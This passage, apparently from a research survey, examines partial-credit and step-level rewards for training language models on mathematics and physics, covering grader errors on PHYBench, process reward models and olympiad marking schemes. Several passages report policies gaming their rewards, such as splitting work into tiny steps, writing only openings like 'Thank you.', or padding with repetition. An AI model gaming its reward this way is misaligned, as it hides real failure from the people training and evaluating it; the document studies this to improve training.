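But relative uncertainty also falls if every wrong answer gets the same number of points. If a program gave 30 points to each wrong answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average would rise from about 37 to 56 and its standard deviation would shrink by 30%. By the same formula, this uninformative bonus would be 4.7 times as efficient as accuracy, compared with 2.4 times for EED on that model. Qiu and colleagues noticed a version of this effect when raising the maximum score for wrong answers from 60 to 70 made EED look more efficient, which they call an artefact.

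A fairer test is how clearly a score separates two models, because a flat bonus shrinks the gap between them along with the uncertainty. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 is 5.0 standard errors under EED and 4.5 under accuracy. Between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, it is 6.6 under EED and 5.3 under accuracy. For these pairs, switching to EED is equivalent to adding about 20% and 50% more problems, which is a real gain but far less than 200%.

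### Correct answers that scored zero

The ranking and the efficiency figures both depend on the program marking correct answers as correct. In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues reported in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that it often doesn't. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the 100 PHYBench problems with public solutions. On 56 problems, no attempt reached an EED score of 100, and physicists then reviewed one response to each. They found that the model was wrong on 3, the question or its reference answer was faulty on 13, and the program had rejected a correct answer on 40.

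In one of the 40, the task is to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls, with a fourth ball of the same weight P resting on top. The model answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom by √6 gives the reference answer, √6P/18, but EED scored the response 0. The audit doesn't identify the cause, but SymPy normally rewrites 1/√6 as √6/6 automatically, so the program probably failed to read the LaTeX and applied its rule that any failure scores 0.

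Partial credit didn't lessen this grading error, and when it does lessen one, the error is harder to find. If the program scores an equivalent answer as nearly correct, the answer might get 45 points, which looks reasonable in a table of averages. Ansari and colleagues therefore counted only a score of 100 as acceptance.

After correction, GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy on PHYBench rose from 26.5% on all 100 problems with the original grader to 90.2% on the 87 sound problems with a language model as judge. Although the problem set also changed, the review suggests that the original grader caused most of the difference. In the review run, the model had 44 accepted answers and 40 wrongly rejected ones, which together account for 84 of the 87 sound problems.

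The grader's mistakes also didn't affect all models equally:

| Model | PHYBench accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

A 20-point gap between first and last place disappeared. The near-identical rankings from EED and accuracy in the original paper are therefore weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because both scores depend on the same program to read the answers. If the program misreads answers because of how a model writes them, the model loses marks on both scores.

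The same audit covered other benchmarks, and the faults depended on the type of grader. PRISM-Physics, a set of advanced problems, uses fixed rules, as PHYBench does. UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, uses both rules and a language model. HLE-Physics, the physics part of a broad test written by experts, uses a language model.

| Benchmark | Rejected problems | Grader at fault | Question or reference at fault | Model at fault |
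|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 40 | 13 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 48 | 26 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The boundaries between these categories are a little unclear. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. In nearly all the disagreements, one of the two blamed the question. One blamed the grader and the other blamed the model in only three cases.

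The two kinds of fault need different fixes. A better equivalence check would correct the score on the rope problem. It would also have corrected the score of a response to a PRISM-Physics question about a diver, which matched the reference in all four parts and still scored 0. If the program had misread only one part, separate credit for each part would have reduced the marks lost. But no grader can make up for a wrong reference answer. In one PHYBench problem about two spacecraft, the reference expression simplifies to zero for all speeds, and the reviewer confirmed that this is wrong. In training, a graded reward on that problem would favour the rollouts that came closest to the wrong answer.

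### Does a near miss come from nearly right reasoning?

Even a program that reads every answer perfectly has to assume that distance in the answer reflects distance in the reasoning. The AIME problem shows how badly this can fail for numbers. The right values of n are 1, 9, 10 and 18, and there are many ways to miss some of them:

| Values of n found | Answer | Closeness p |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 18 | 37 | 0.97 |
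| 1, 9, 18 | 28 | 0.79 |
| 10, 18 (solution B) | 28 | 0.79 |
| 1, 9, 10 | 20 | 0.68 |
| None (solution D) | 0 | 0.50 |
| None (a guess) | 37 | 0.97 |

Three of these solutions each miss one value, but their scores range from 0.68 to 0.97, depending only on how large the missing value is. Solution B misses two values and still scores higher than one of those three. A lucky guess of 37, made without any mathematics, scores well above B.

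GRPO would amplify the error. A group with the guess, two copies of B and one D would provide no learning signal under a binary reward. If p is the reward, the guess has an advantage of +1.24, each B has +0.16 and D has −1.56. The update would reinforce the guess about eight times as strongly as each B, which contains the useful factoring.

Good reasoning can also end far from the right number. Ansari and colleagues describe an HLE-Physics problem whose answer is the sum of the symmetry factors of some diagrams. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the factors, which gives about 0.09 rather than the correct 192. A teacher would probably give most of the marks, but the closeness score is 0.50, the same as for an answer of 0.

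EED should work better on formulas than on numbers, because formulas carry more information. To motivate it, Qiu and colleagues compare two wrong answers to an electromagnetism problem. One differs from the reference only in having a 2 instead of a 4, while the other has a completely different structure. They attribute the first to a minor computational error and the second to a fundamental misunderstanding. This is plausible, but a missing factor of 2 can also come from using the wrong physical law.

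Their own study of errors suggests that wrong physics is a more common cause than careless slips. They located the first mistake in solutions by seven models to 50 problems. Depending on the model, 79% to 96% of first mistakes came after the model had understood the physical situation correctly. Of those, 87% to 99% came from introducing an equation that didn't hold, such as conservation of angular momentum where an outside torque acts. Only 1% to 13% were slips in manipulating equations the model already had. Such slips make the best case for giving partial credit with EED, but they are not the typical mistake. Near misses may still deserve partial credit, because a wrong equation can leave most of a solution intact.

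A small slip can also change a formula a lot. In another experiment, the same researchers gave models a partial derivation of the temperature of the Martian atmosphere, after deliberately removing the square from the law of gravity. Continuing from this error gives a temperature that is the same at every height, whereas in the correct formula it falls with height. The one wrong exponent makes the final formula differ from the reference in several places.

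A wrong answer's closeness to the correct one is more informative when the answer comes from a chain of approximations or from a formula that adds separate contributions. It is least informative in number theory and counting, where neighbouring whole numbers are usually unrelated. Competition mathematics includes many problems of both kinds.

### Training on similarity

Symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a table of data, is a more favourable test because the formula is the whole solution, with no derivation that a final-answer score would leave out. Two related projects have used expression similarity as a reward for language models, both with GRPO and groups of eight responses.

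Hua, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor*, compared each formula the model produced with the true one after replacing the coefficients with placeholders. Their similarity score averages six features, including which operators, functions and variables appear. The reward combined this score with how well the formula fitted the data, a penalty for invalid formulas and a large bonus for exactly the right form. Reinforcement learning, applied after fine-tuning on example formulas, improved the fit, measured by R² (1 is perfect), from 0.313 to 0.540, but did not bring the formulas closer to the true ones. The average similarity score fell slightly, from 0.590 to 0.574, even though it was part of the reward. A second measure of form, based on a language model's judgement, barely changed, from 0.406 to 0.403.

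A follow-up, *SymbolicLM* (Yao, Hua and colleagues, 2026), gives partial credit only to formulas that the program can parse and whose physical dimensions match. Any other formula gets a reward of 0, however similar it looks to the correct one. The dimension check addresses a weakness of EED, which can give a high score to a dimensionally impossible answer. Fine-tuning on examples raised the share of formulas accurate at every test point from about 1% to 43.75%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 46.48%. In both projects the reward had several parts, so the results don't show what similarity contributed by itself.

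By contrast, *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces a graded reward with a binary one. Its system builds a formula one symbol at a time, using a smaller network rather than a language model. Earlier systems of this kind received a higher reward the better the formula fitted the data. Sun and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if the formula is accurate at every data point, and 0 otherwise.

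They give two reasons. A formula with the wrong structure can still fit closely if it is flexible enough, so the search may settle on it. Formulas with quite different structures can also have similar errors, so the reward doesn't indicate which of them to develop further. In their example, several methods found formulas that fit 20 data points between −1 and 1 well but depart from the true curve outside that range.

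The system recovered every test formula of up to 14 symbols and 88% of those with 15 or 16. Deep Symbolic Regression, an older reinforcement learning method with an error-based reward, recovered 29% of the formulas with 15 or 16 symbols. Neither recovered any formula longer than 30 symbols. The two systems differ in much more than the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. However, the authors report that removing their reward function hurt performance.

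The binary reward alone would probably have failed, because almost every early attempt misses the target and the network would receive only zeros. Sun and colleagues therefore change the target afterwards. If a failed attempt produced some other set of values along the way, the system stores it as a successful attempt at producing those values, so the network learns from failures without any reward for being close. Mathematical solutions are harder to reuse in this way. Solution B correctly answers a version of the AIME problem in which n must be at least 10, but someone would have to notice that, write the new problem and check that B's reasoning solves it.

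## How are the individual steps of a solution scored?

Rewarding good work in a failed solution requires scoring the steps, because the final answer contains little information about them. Researchers usually do this with a process reward model, a language model that reads a problem and part of a solution and outputs a number for the latest step. They use that number to represent at least three things: whether the step is valid, how likely the solution is to succeed from there, or how much the step changed that likelihood. A step can score well on one of these measures and badly on another, so the choice of measure matters when the policy is trained to get high scores.

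### Is the step valid?

The most direct way to find out whether a step is valid is to ask a person. Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers in 2022. The next year, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators judge the steps of model-written solutions and published about 800,000 labels as PRM800K. Researchers still use this dataset, and Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained the step grader on it for their experiments in *Stop Summation* (2025), described below.

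Validity is close to what a teacher checks, but it isn't always easy to judge. In solution B, the line that lists the pairs (35, 1) and (7, 5) is true if it means that both pairs multiply to 35, and false if it means that no other pairs do. An annotator has to decide which reading to score. A valid step can also be useless, like the correct calculation of the discriminant in solution D. An incorrect step can help by ruling out a branch of the search, as Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*.

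Step labels are expensive, and errors in them carry over to the grader. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that existing training methods depend heavily on precise labels, which remain hard to get, and that researchers should judge a step grader by the policy it is used to train.

### How likely is success from here?

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. According to *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024), a program cuts a solution off after some step, has a model complete it eight times, and checks the answers. The step's soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise. Both are Monte Carlo labels, meaning they are estimated from random samples.

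Suppose the program does this at every point in solution B, with these results:

| Solution B as far as | Right completions | Soft label | Hard label | Change in soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1 | |
| The completed square | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 | +0.125 |
| The factored equation | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.125 |
| The two pairs | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.50 |
| n = 18 and n = 10 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | −0.125 |
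| The answer 28 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

In two of the eight completions after the short list, the model adds the missing pairs, since the factors can come in either order. The hard label is therefore 1, which counts the mistake as a good step. The soft label of 0.25 is more sensible, but it depends on which model writes the completions. If that model usually rechecks its lists, seven of the eight completions might add the missing pairs, and the same mistake would score 0.875. So a Monte Carlo label partly measures how well the model recovers from a step rather than how good the step is.

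The opposite error happens on hard problems. If the chance of success after a correct step is 10%, all eight completions fail 43% of the time and the step gets a 0. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) uses hard labels with only five completions, which would raise that figure to 59%.

Sampling also takes a lot of computation. A ten-step solution needs 80 completions. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting the labels and training a grader this way takes 38.8 times as much computation as training one on final outcomes.

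### Did the step help?

On an easy problem, a solution is likely to succeed after almost every step, including one that restates the question. A progress score corrects for this by measuring only how much the step changed the chance of success, which is also the credit the step gets on average from a binary reward. The last column of the table gives these scores for solution B. The mistake scores −0.5, while a restatement would score about 0.

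Progress scores amplify the sampling noise, since each is the difference between two estimates. With eight completions, the factoring step's score of +0.125 has a standard error of about 0.23. Detecting progress of that size in a single solution takes far more than eight completions.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids sampling by using the known answer. After each step, it computes the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to that answer. A step earns credit only if it raises this value above its previous high. If the policy's probability for the answer 38 rises from 20% to 60%, falls to 30% and returns to 60%, the second rise earns nothing, so the same gain isn't credited twice. The method uses these scores to choose which steps to penalize for length. It would probably work badly where the policy has already memorized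 the answer, because no step could then raise the answer's probability much.

### Step scores without step labels

Yuan and colleagues found a way to get step scores from labels on whole solutions. They train a language model, π_φ, to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but define its score for a solution y in an unusual way:

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π_φ(y) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text, π_ref(y) is the probability from a fixed reference model, and β is a constant (0.05 in their experiments). Training raises r for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term per token:

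r_t = β log [π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t)]

The symbol y_<t stands for the problem and all earlier tokens. If π_φ gives a token a probability of 60% and the reference model gives it 30%, the token's score is 0.05 × ln 2, or about +0.035. If the probabilities are 10% and 40%, the score is about −0.069. A step's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

It isn't obvious that these terms should mean anything individually. But let q_t be the sum of the scores up to token t. Yuan and colleagues prove that

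q_t = β log E[exp(r(y) / β)]

where the average E runs over the reference model's completions from that point. The reason is that exp(r/β) is just the ratio π_φ/π_ref. Averaging over the reference model's completions cancels π_ref for the remaining tokens and leaves π_φ's probabilities for them, which sum to 1. So q_t is a kind of average of the final scores of possible completions. It lies between their plain average, which corresponds to the soft Monte Carlo label, and their maximum, which corresponds to the hard one, and it requires no sampling.

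The proof guarantees that the token scores agree with π_φ's evaluations of whole solutions, but those evaluations may be wrong. If π_φ has learned to identify failed solutions by their style, it will give low scores to stylistic tokens. The scores also have no common scale across problems. The same identity implies that the average r over the reference model's solutions is at most 0, even on a problem that the reference model always solves.

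The scores worked well for choosing among finished solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained their grader on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, and it beat their own version of *Math-Shepherd*. Adding step labels brought no further improvement.

Cui and colleagues turned these scores into a training method called PRIME. A fixed grader becomes less reliable as the policy changes and writes text unlike the grader's training data, so PRIME updates π_φ on every new batch of rollouts. Relabelling steps at every update would take too much work, but PRIME needs only a correctness label for each final answer, which the verifier already supplies. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, PRIME adds the return from the token scores to the outcome reward, subtracts the average of the other rollouts in the group, and doesn't divide by the standard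 deviation.

The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B after brief imitation training, and it generated four rollouts for each of 150,000 problems. PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient as training on outcomes alone and performed 6.9% better on hard mathematics problems.

### Finding the first mistake

A step score such as 0.7 is hard to check because nobody knows the true value. It is easier to verify where the first mistake occurs, and benchmarks for step graders often test this. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a step grader only to find the first mistake in a wrong solution.

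Of 3,000 failed rollouts examined, 88% began with at least one correct step, and on average 34% of the steps came before the first mistake. A test of whether these correct beginnings were worth keeping used the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME. On 8 of them, the policy failed in all of its first 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt.

This second result is weaker than it looks because the policy made 32 further attempts from each beginning, or up to 1,024 per problem. A policy with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem from scratch would fail 32 times in a row 85% of the time, but would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts more than 99% of the time. A fair comparison would give the policy the same number of attempts from scratch.

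Their method is called Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization, or VPPO. A 7-billion-parameter step grader scores each step of a wrong rollout, and the program treats the first step with a score under 0.8 as the first mistake. Before subtracting the group average, it gives each token

- 1 if the rollout's final answer is right,
- α = 0.5 if the answer is wrong but the token comes before the first mistake,
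- 0 otherwise.

In CAPO, Xie and colleagues instead ask a general-purpose language model to list all the faulty steps. The reward for each token is

R = 2r − f

where r is the binary reward and f is 1 if the token belongs to a faulty step and 0 otherwise. The judge, a model with 70 or 72 billion parameters, writes four critiques of each rollout. A step counts as faulty if all four critiques name it, or in another version if at least half do. The program then normalises over all the tokens in the group, using both the mean and the standard deviation.

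To apply both methods to the AIME problem, suppose that the four solutions are equally long, that the short list of pairs begins halfway through B, and that the judge faults the second half of B and all of D. The table also includes the harder group from earlier, which has two copies of B and two of D.

| Group | Tokens | GRPO, binary | VPPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A and C | +1 | +0.44 | +0.98 |
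| A, B, C, D | B before the short list | −1 | −0.06 | −0.44 |
| A, B, C, D | B from the short list on | −1 | −0.56 | −1.15 |
| A, B, C, D | D | −1 | −0.56 | −1.15 |
| B, B, D, D | B before the short list | 0 | +0.38 | +1.73 |
| B, B, D, D | B from the short list on | 0 | −0.13 | −0.58 |
| B, B, D, D | D | 0 | −0.13 | −0.58 |

Both methods score B's algebra separately from its mistake. But the algebra still gets a small penalty when half the group is right, because it scores lower than a full solution. It gets a clear boost only when the whole group is wrong. For stronger models, Liu and colleagues describe a variant that sets any negative advantage on the correct beginning of a solution to 0.

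VPPO doesn't check the steps of solutions with correct answers, so solution C keeps its full reward. CAPO can reduce C's reward from 2 to 1 on any step the judge marks as wrong. For D, CAPO judges each step separately and might not penalise the correct calculation of the discriminant, while VPPO penalises everything after the false claim that opens the solution. For B, both methods depend on the grader detecting an omission, which is probably harder than detecting a false equation.

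Marking the boundary gives the policy a new way to hack the reward. VPPO's policy numbers its steps, and the program splits the text at those numbers. When Liu and colleagues rewarded everything before the first mistake, the policy learned to cut its work into many tiny steps so that more of the text was rewarded. They now leave the last part of the correct beginning unrewarded, for a stretch as long as the problem statement. In B, some of the factoring would lose its credit as a result.

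Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on problems from MATH. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, including two other ways of using the same kind of information:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (GRPO) | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Binary mixed with the average step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Wrong rollouts marked by their share of steps before the first mistake | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
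| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

The two middle methods combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution, and they did worse than the binary reward in five of six cases. This is some evidence that step scores help by determining which parts of a solution get credit. However, VPPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so its gain may not all come from rewarding the beginnings of solutions.

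Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for VPPO. They consider a problem that takes H steps in a row and has very few correct paths. They prove that a policy that learns only from final answers needs on the order of 2^H/H samples, because it has to find a complete path by chance. If the policy learns how far each attempt was correct, it can get one step right at a time and needs on the order of H samples. For H = 20, 2^H/H is about 52,000. Real problems are less extreme, because a trained policy doesn't choose its steps blindly and a real grader makes mistakes.

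Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.8% on four mathematics benchmarks after training with CAPO, compared with 31.2% with GRPO. A control run in which a model judged only the outcome reached 31.1%, which suggests that the gain came from judging steps rather than from using a judge. But Qwen2.5-7B had already scored 31.3% before reinforcement learning, so GRPO hadn't improved it and was a fairly weak baseline.

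The size of the penalty also affects accuracy. When Xie and colleagues raised the weight on faulty steps from 1 to 5 for a smaller policy, accuracy on competition problems from the 2023 AMC fell from 23.9% to 16.6%. They found that too heavy a penalty makes the policy write long strings of simple, correct steps and get the answer wrong more often.

### Adding, multiplying or taking the worst

Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with its return, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. For progress scores this is harmless, since a step that changes nothing adds nothing. Scores for validity or for the chance of success are different, because every step can add a positive amount. Suppose a correct step scores 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1:

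| Solution | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 correct steps | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| 10 correct steps | 9.0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 4 correct steps, 1 wrong | 3.7 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| 9 correct steps, 1 wrong | 8.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

Summing the step scores gives a ten-step solution with one mistake almost twice the score of a five-step solution with none, so the policy can raise its reward by padding. Multiplying them lowers the score of a correct solution for being long. Only taking the minimum is unaffected by the number of steps, as long as the additional steps score no lower than the lowest existing one.

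Cheng and colleagues argue for the minimum partly because researchers already use it to choose among finished solutions. In their method, PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0. The program does this by reweighting the step scores:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

With T = 0.1, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. Suppose the grader gives four steps of solution B the scores 0.9, 0.9, −0.8 and 0.5, where the third step is the one with the short list. The reweighted scores are approximately 0, 0, −0.8 and 0. Summing these from each step to the end gives returns of approximately −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and 0.

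PURE therefore penalises B's algebra as heavily as the mistake that follows it. Cheng and colleagues argue that the earlier steps led the policy to the bad one. VPPO is based on the opposite view, that the correct beginning is worth preserving. PURE's penalty on the good steps can still average out over many rollouts, as with a binary reward, but it doesn't protect them within a single solution. PURE is more stable than the sum.

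That advantage was large in their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems with eight rollouts each. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. The policy had learned to write opening remarks about how to approach the problem, which the grader scored highly, without going on to solve it. With the minimum, the results were:

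| Reward | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores only | 49.3% |
| Step scores, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Most of the combined method's lead comes from one benchmark, the 2023 AMC, where it scored 82.5% and the others each scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, it averaged 46.0% and the others about 45.3% each. The combined method also came first with two other starting models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points. Training with step scores had a clearer benefit in speed, reaching the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% as many training steps.

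Reward hacking still occurred with the minimum, but it started later. In the run with step scores only, the true success rate fell sharply from training step 270 while the step scores kept rising. The policy had begun to answer with "Thank you." or nothing. The grader processes text from left to right, so it scored these answers as harmless openings and could not take into account that nothing followed. The 49.3% comes from the best version saved during the run.

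Other parts of the calculation can reintroduce a length bias. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average reward per step instead of per token, solutions with more steps had more deducted. The policy ended up writing each solution as a single step, so the step grader had nothing to compare.

### Tying each step to the outcome

The product has a natural meaning if each factor is the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps were. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build their Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) on this. Their grader estimates h_t, the probability that step t is the one that puts the solution beyond rescue, given that it could still succeed before. The chance of reaching the right answer after all T steps is then

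S(T) = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_T)

and the reward for each step is r_t = log(1 − h_t). The rewards add up to log S(T), so the step scores and the predicted outcome can't drift apart. No reward is ever above 0, so padding earns nothing.

For solution B, the grader might estimate h at 0.02 for completing the square, 0.05 for factoring and 0.90 for the short list. S falls to 0.09, and the rewards are −0.02, −0.05 and −2.30, so nearly all of the penalty goes to the step with the mistake.

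Zhang and colleagues present this as potential-based reward shaping, a known technique for adding intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. That guarantee applies when there is an original reward. Their runs without a verifier had no original reward, so the policy was maximising the grader's estimate of S(T), and the guarantee does not protect against errors in that estimate.

CRM also relies on a solution having a point after which it can no longer reach the correct answer. If a policy often catches its own mistakes, that point may come only when it states the final answer, in which case the step rewards add little information beyond the outcome.

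The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a training set of 57,000 problems. The graders learned from the *Math-Shepherd* data. Averaging the published results over six benchmarks gives:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step grader, no verifier | 36.9% |
| PURE, no verifier | 42.2% |
| Verifier only | 43.7% |
| CRM, no verifier | 48.5% |
| CRM and verifier | 49.7% |

CRM beat the verifier without using any answers during reinforcement learning, although its grader was trained on problems with known answers. Some of the differences are noisy. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, CRM alone solved 13 and CRM with the verifier solved 10. Without that benchmark, CRM's lead over the verifier shrinks from 4.8 points to 3.2. With the ordinary step grader, the reward rose while accuracy fell, as the policy filled its solutions with repetition.

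### Steps that a machine can check

In formal mathematics, a program can check each step of a proof without a trained grader. In the formal language Lean, the user writes a proof as a series of commands called tactics, each of which simplifies what remains to be proved, and Lean reports an error where a tactic fails. Kim and Yun (2026) used these reports as step rewards in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*.

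Lean would catch the mistake in solution B, because no tactic can prove the false claim that (35, 1) and (7, 5) are the only factor pairs. But Lean checks only that a step is sound, so D's calculation of the discriminant would pass.

Kim and Yun reward each tactic as follows:

- 1 if the whole proof succeeds,
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error,
- −0.10 if the proof fails and the tactic contains the first error or comes after it.

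They subtract the group's success rate from this and add the result to GRPO's usual advantage, but only on the first token of each tactic. That token normally names the tactic, such as "intro" or "apply", and so determines the strategy. When they spread the step reward over all of a tactic's tokens instead, their main model proved 57.8% of MiniF2F theorems within 64 attempts, down from 59.2%.

Tactics before the first error in a failed proof receive partial credit here as a slightly smaller penalty. When one of four proof attempts succeeds, the first token of a tactic has an advantage of +2.48 in the successful proof. In a failed proof, the advantage is −0.88 before the first error and −0.93 from the error on. If all four attempts fail, the last two values become −0.05 and −0.10, so the update discourages every tactic the policy tried, but discourages those before the error somewhat less.

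They trained two 7-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 theorems, with four attempts each and a 15-second limit for checking a proof. The table gives the share of theorems that each prover solved at least once in 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains competition problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

| Training reward | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet |
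|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Outcome only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Outcome and tactics | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

The combination was never worse than the outcome reward, but its lead was at most 1.3 points, or about three theorems on MiniF2F. Tactic rewards alone did not change STP-Lean's score on MiniF2F and lowered it on ProofNet. Kim and Yun say this happened because training had no overall objective and so settled too early. The tactic reward does give 1 to every tactic in a complete proof, so even these runs rewarded success, though only on the first tokens.

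Another of their tests casts doubt on how much the step information itself contributed. They gave every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty of −0.10, which removes the distinction between sound and faulty steps. On MiniF2F, STP-Lean then solved 57.7% of theorems within 32 attempts and 58.7% within 64. It had solved 57.1% and 59.2% with the distinction, and 55.7% and 57.9% with the outcome reward alone. Most of the gain on that benchmark therefore remained without any partial credit, and may come from the additional weight on the first token of each tactic. On ProofNet, removing the distinction lowered the results by about one point, to 17.6% and 18.1%.

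## How does a marking scheme turn a whole solution into a mark?

Lean can check only proofs written in Lean, and most solutions are in ordinary prose. Olympiad juries mark prose solutions by agreeing in advance on what each part is worth, and a marking scheme for training works in much the same way. A grader, usually a language model, reads the whole solution alongside the scheme and gives it a single mark, which is the outcome reward for that rollout.

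### A scheme for one olympiad problem

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a marking scheme for Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, the US national mathematical olympiad. The task is to prove that a polynomial P has a nonreal root, given two conditions. First, P has degree n, real coefficients, no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0. Second, for some k smaller than n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient.

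The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction in four stages:

1. **Reduction.** It is enough to treat n = k + 1, because any k + 1 of the roots define a smaller polynomial with the same property.
2. **Pigeonhole.** Removing one factor from P leaves a polynomial of degree k, which must have a zero coefficient. There are n factors to remove, so there are n such polynomials. Their first and last coefficients can't be zero, which leaves only n − 2 positions. Two of the polynomials must therefore have a zero in the same position.
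3. **Consecutive zeros.** Suppose these two come from removing x + r₁ and x + r₂, and let Q be what is left after removing both. If b_m is the coefficient of x^m in Q, the shared zero means that b_{m−1} + r₁b_m = 0 and b_{m−1} + r₂b_m = 0. Subtracting gives (r₁ − r₂)b_m = 0. Since r₁ and r₂ differ, b_m = 0, and then b_{m−1} = 0 too.
4. **Lemma.** A polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients can't have all its roots real and distinct. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative has a root between any two roots of the polynomial, so differentiating keeps the roots real and distinct. But differentiating Q until the two zeros become its last two coefficients gives a double root at 0.

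The scheme awards 1 mark for the reduction and 2 for each of the other stages. A complete proof for k = 1 also earns the first mark, and a partial proof of the lemma earns 1 of its 2 marks. Further rules then limit the total:

- The mark can't exceed 6 if the reduction has no justification, 5 if the lemma is flawed, or 3 if the proof stops after the pigeonhole argument.
- Minor gaps, such as not using the fact that r₁ and r₂ differ, cost 1 mark.
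- An unjustified "without loss of generality", a bare statement of a theorem, a few specific examples, or the remark that no root is zero earns nothing.

The marking scheme's list of things that earn no marks is especially useful in training. A policy can easily name theorems on any problem, and it would learn to do so if that earned a mark.

Suppose a policy writes an incomplete proof of this problem. It opens with "without loss of generality, n = k + 1" and gives no reason. Its pigeonhole argument is correct, but it then divides by r₁ − r₂ without noting that this isn't zero. For the lemma, it shows that the derivatives have distinct real roots but never finds the double root.

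| Stage | Marks |
|---|---|
| Reduction, asserted without a reason | 0 of 1 |
| Pigeonhole | 2 of 2 |
| Consecutive zeros | 2 of 2 |
| Lemma, half finished | 1 of 2 |
| Deduction for the division by r₁ − r₂ | −1 |
| **Total** | **4 of 7** |

The caps of 6 and 5 make no difference here. The reward is about 0.57 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A verifier that accepts only complete proofs would give this solution 0, the same as a blank page.

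The rules can also conflict. If the half-finished lemma were the only fault, the stages would add up to 6, but a grader that counts the lemma as flawed would lower the mark to 5. A proof that also lacked a justified reduction would add up to 5 and stay there, so both proofs would get the same mark despite the additional gap. A grader that doesn't count an unfinished lemma as flawed would give them 6 and 5. If a model grader applies the rule differently across rollouts, the resulting difference in marks will affect the training update as if it were a difference in quality.

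### Who writes thousands of schemes?

A training set has thousands of problems, so language models write most of the schemes. Ma and colleagues gave a model the problem and its reference solutions and asked for two lists, one of conditions that earn or lose marks and one of trivial remarks that earn nothing. They chose Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the schemes based on ratings and feedback from experts. The experts judged about 85% of the final schemes to be reasonable and of high quality, which leaves about 22 weaker schemes in a collection of 145 problems. In training, a bad scheme affects every rollout for its problem, so sampling more rollouts doesn't average the error out.

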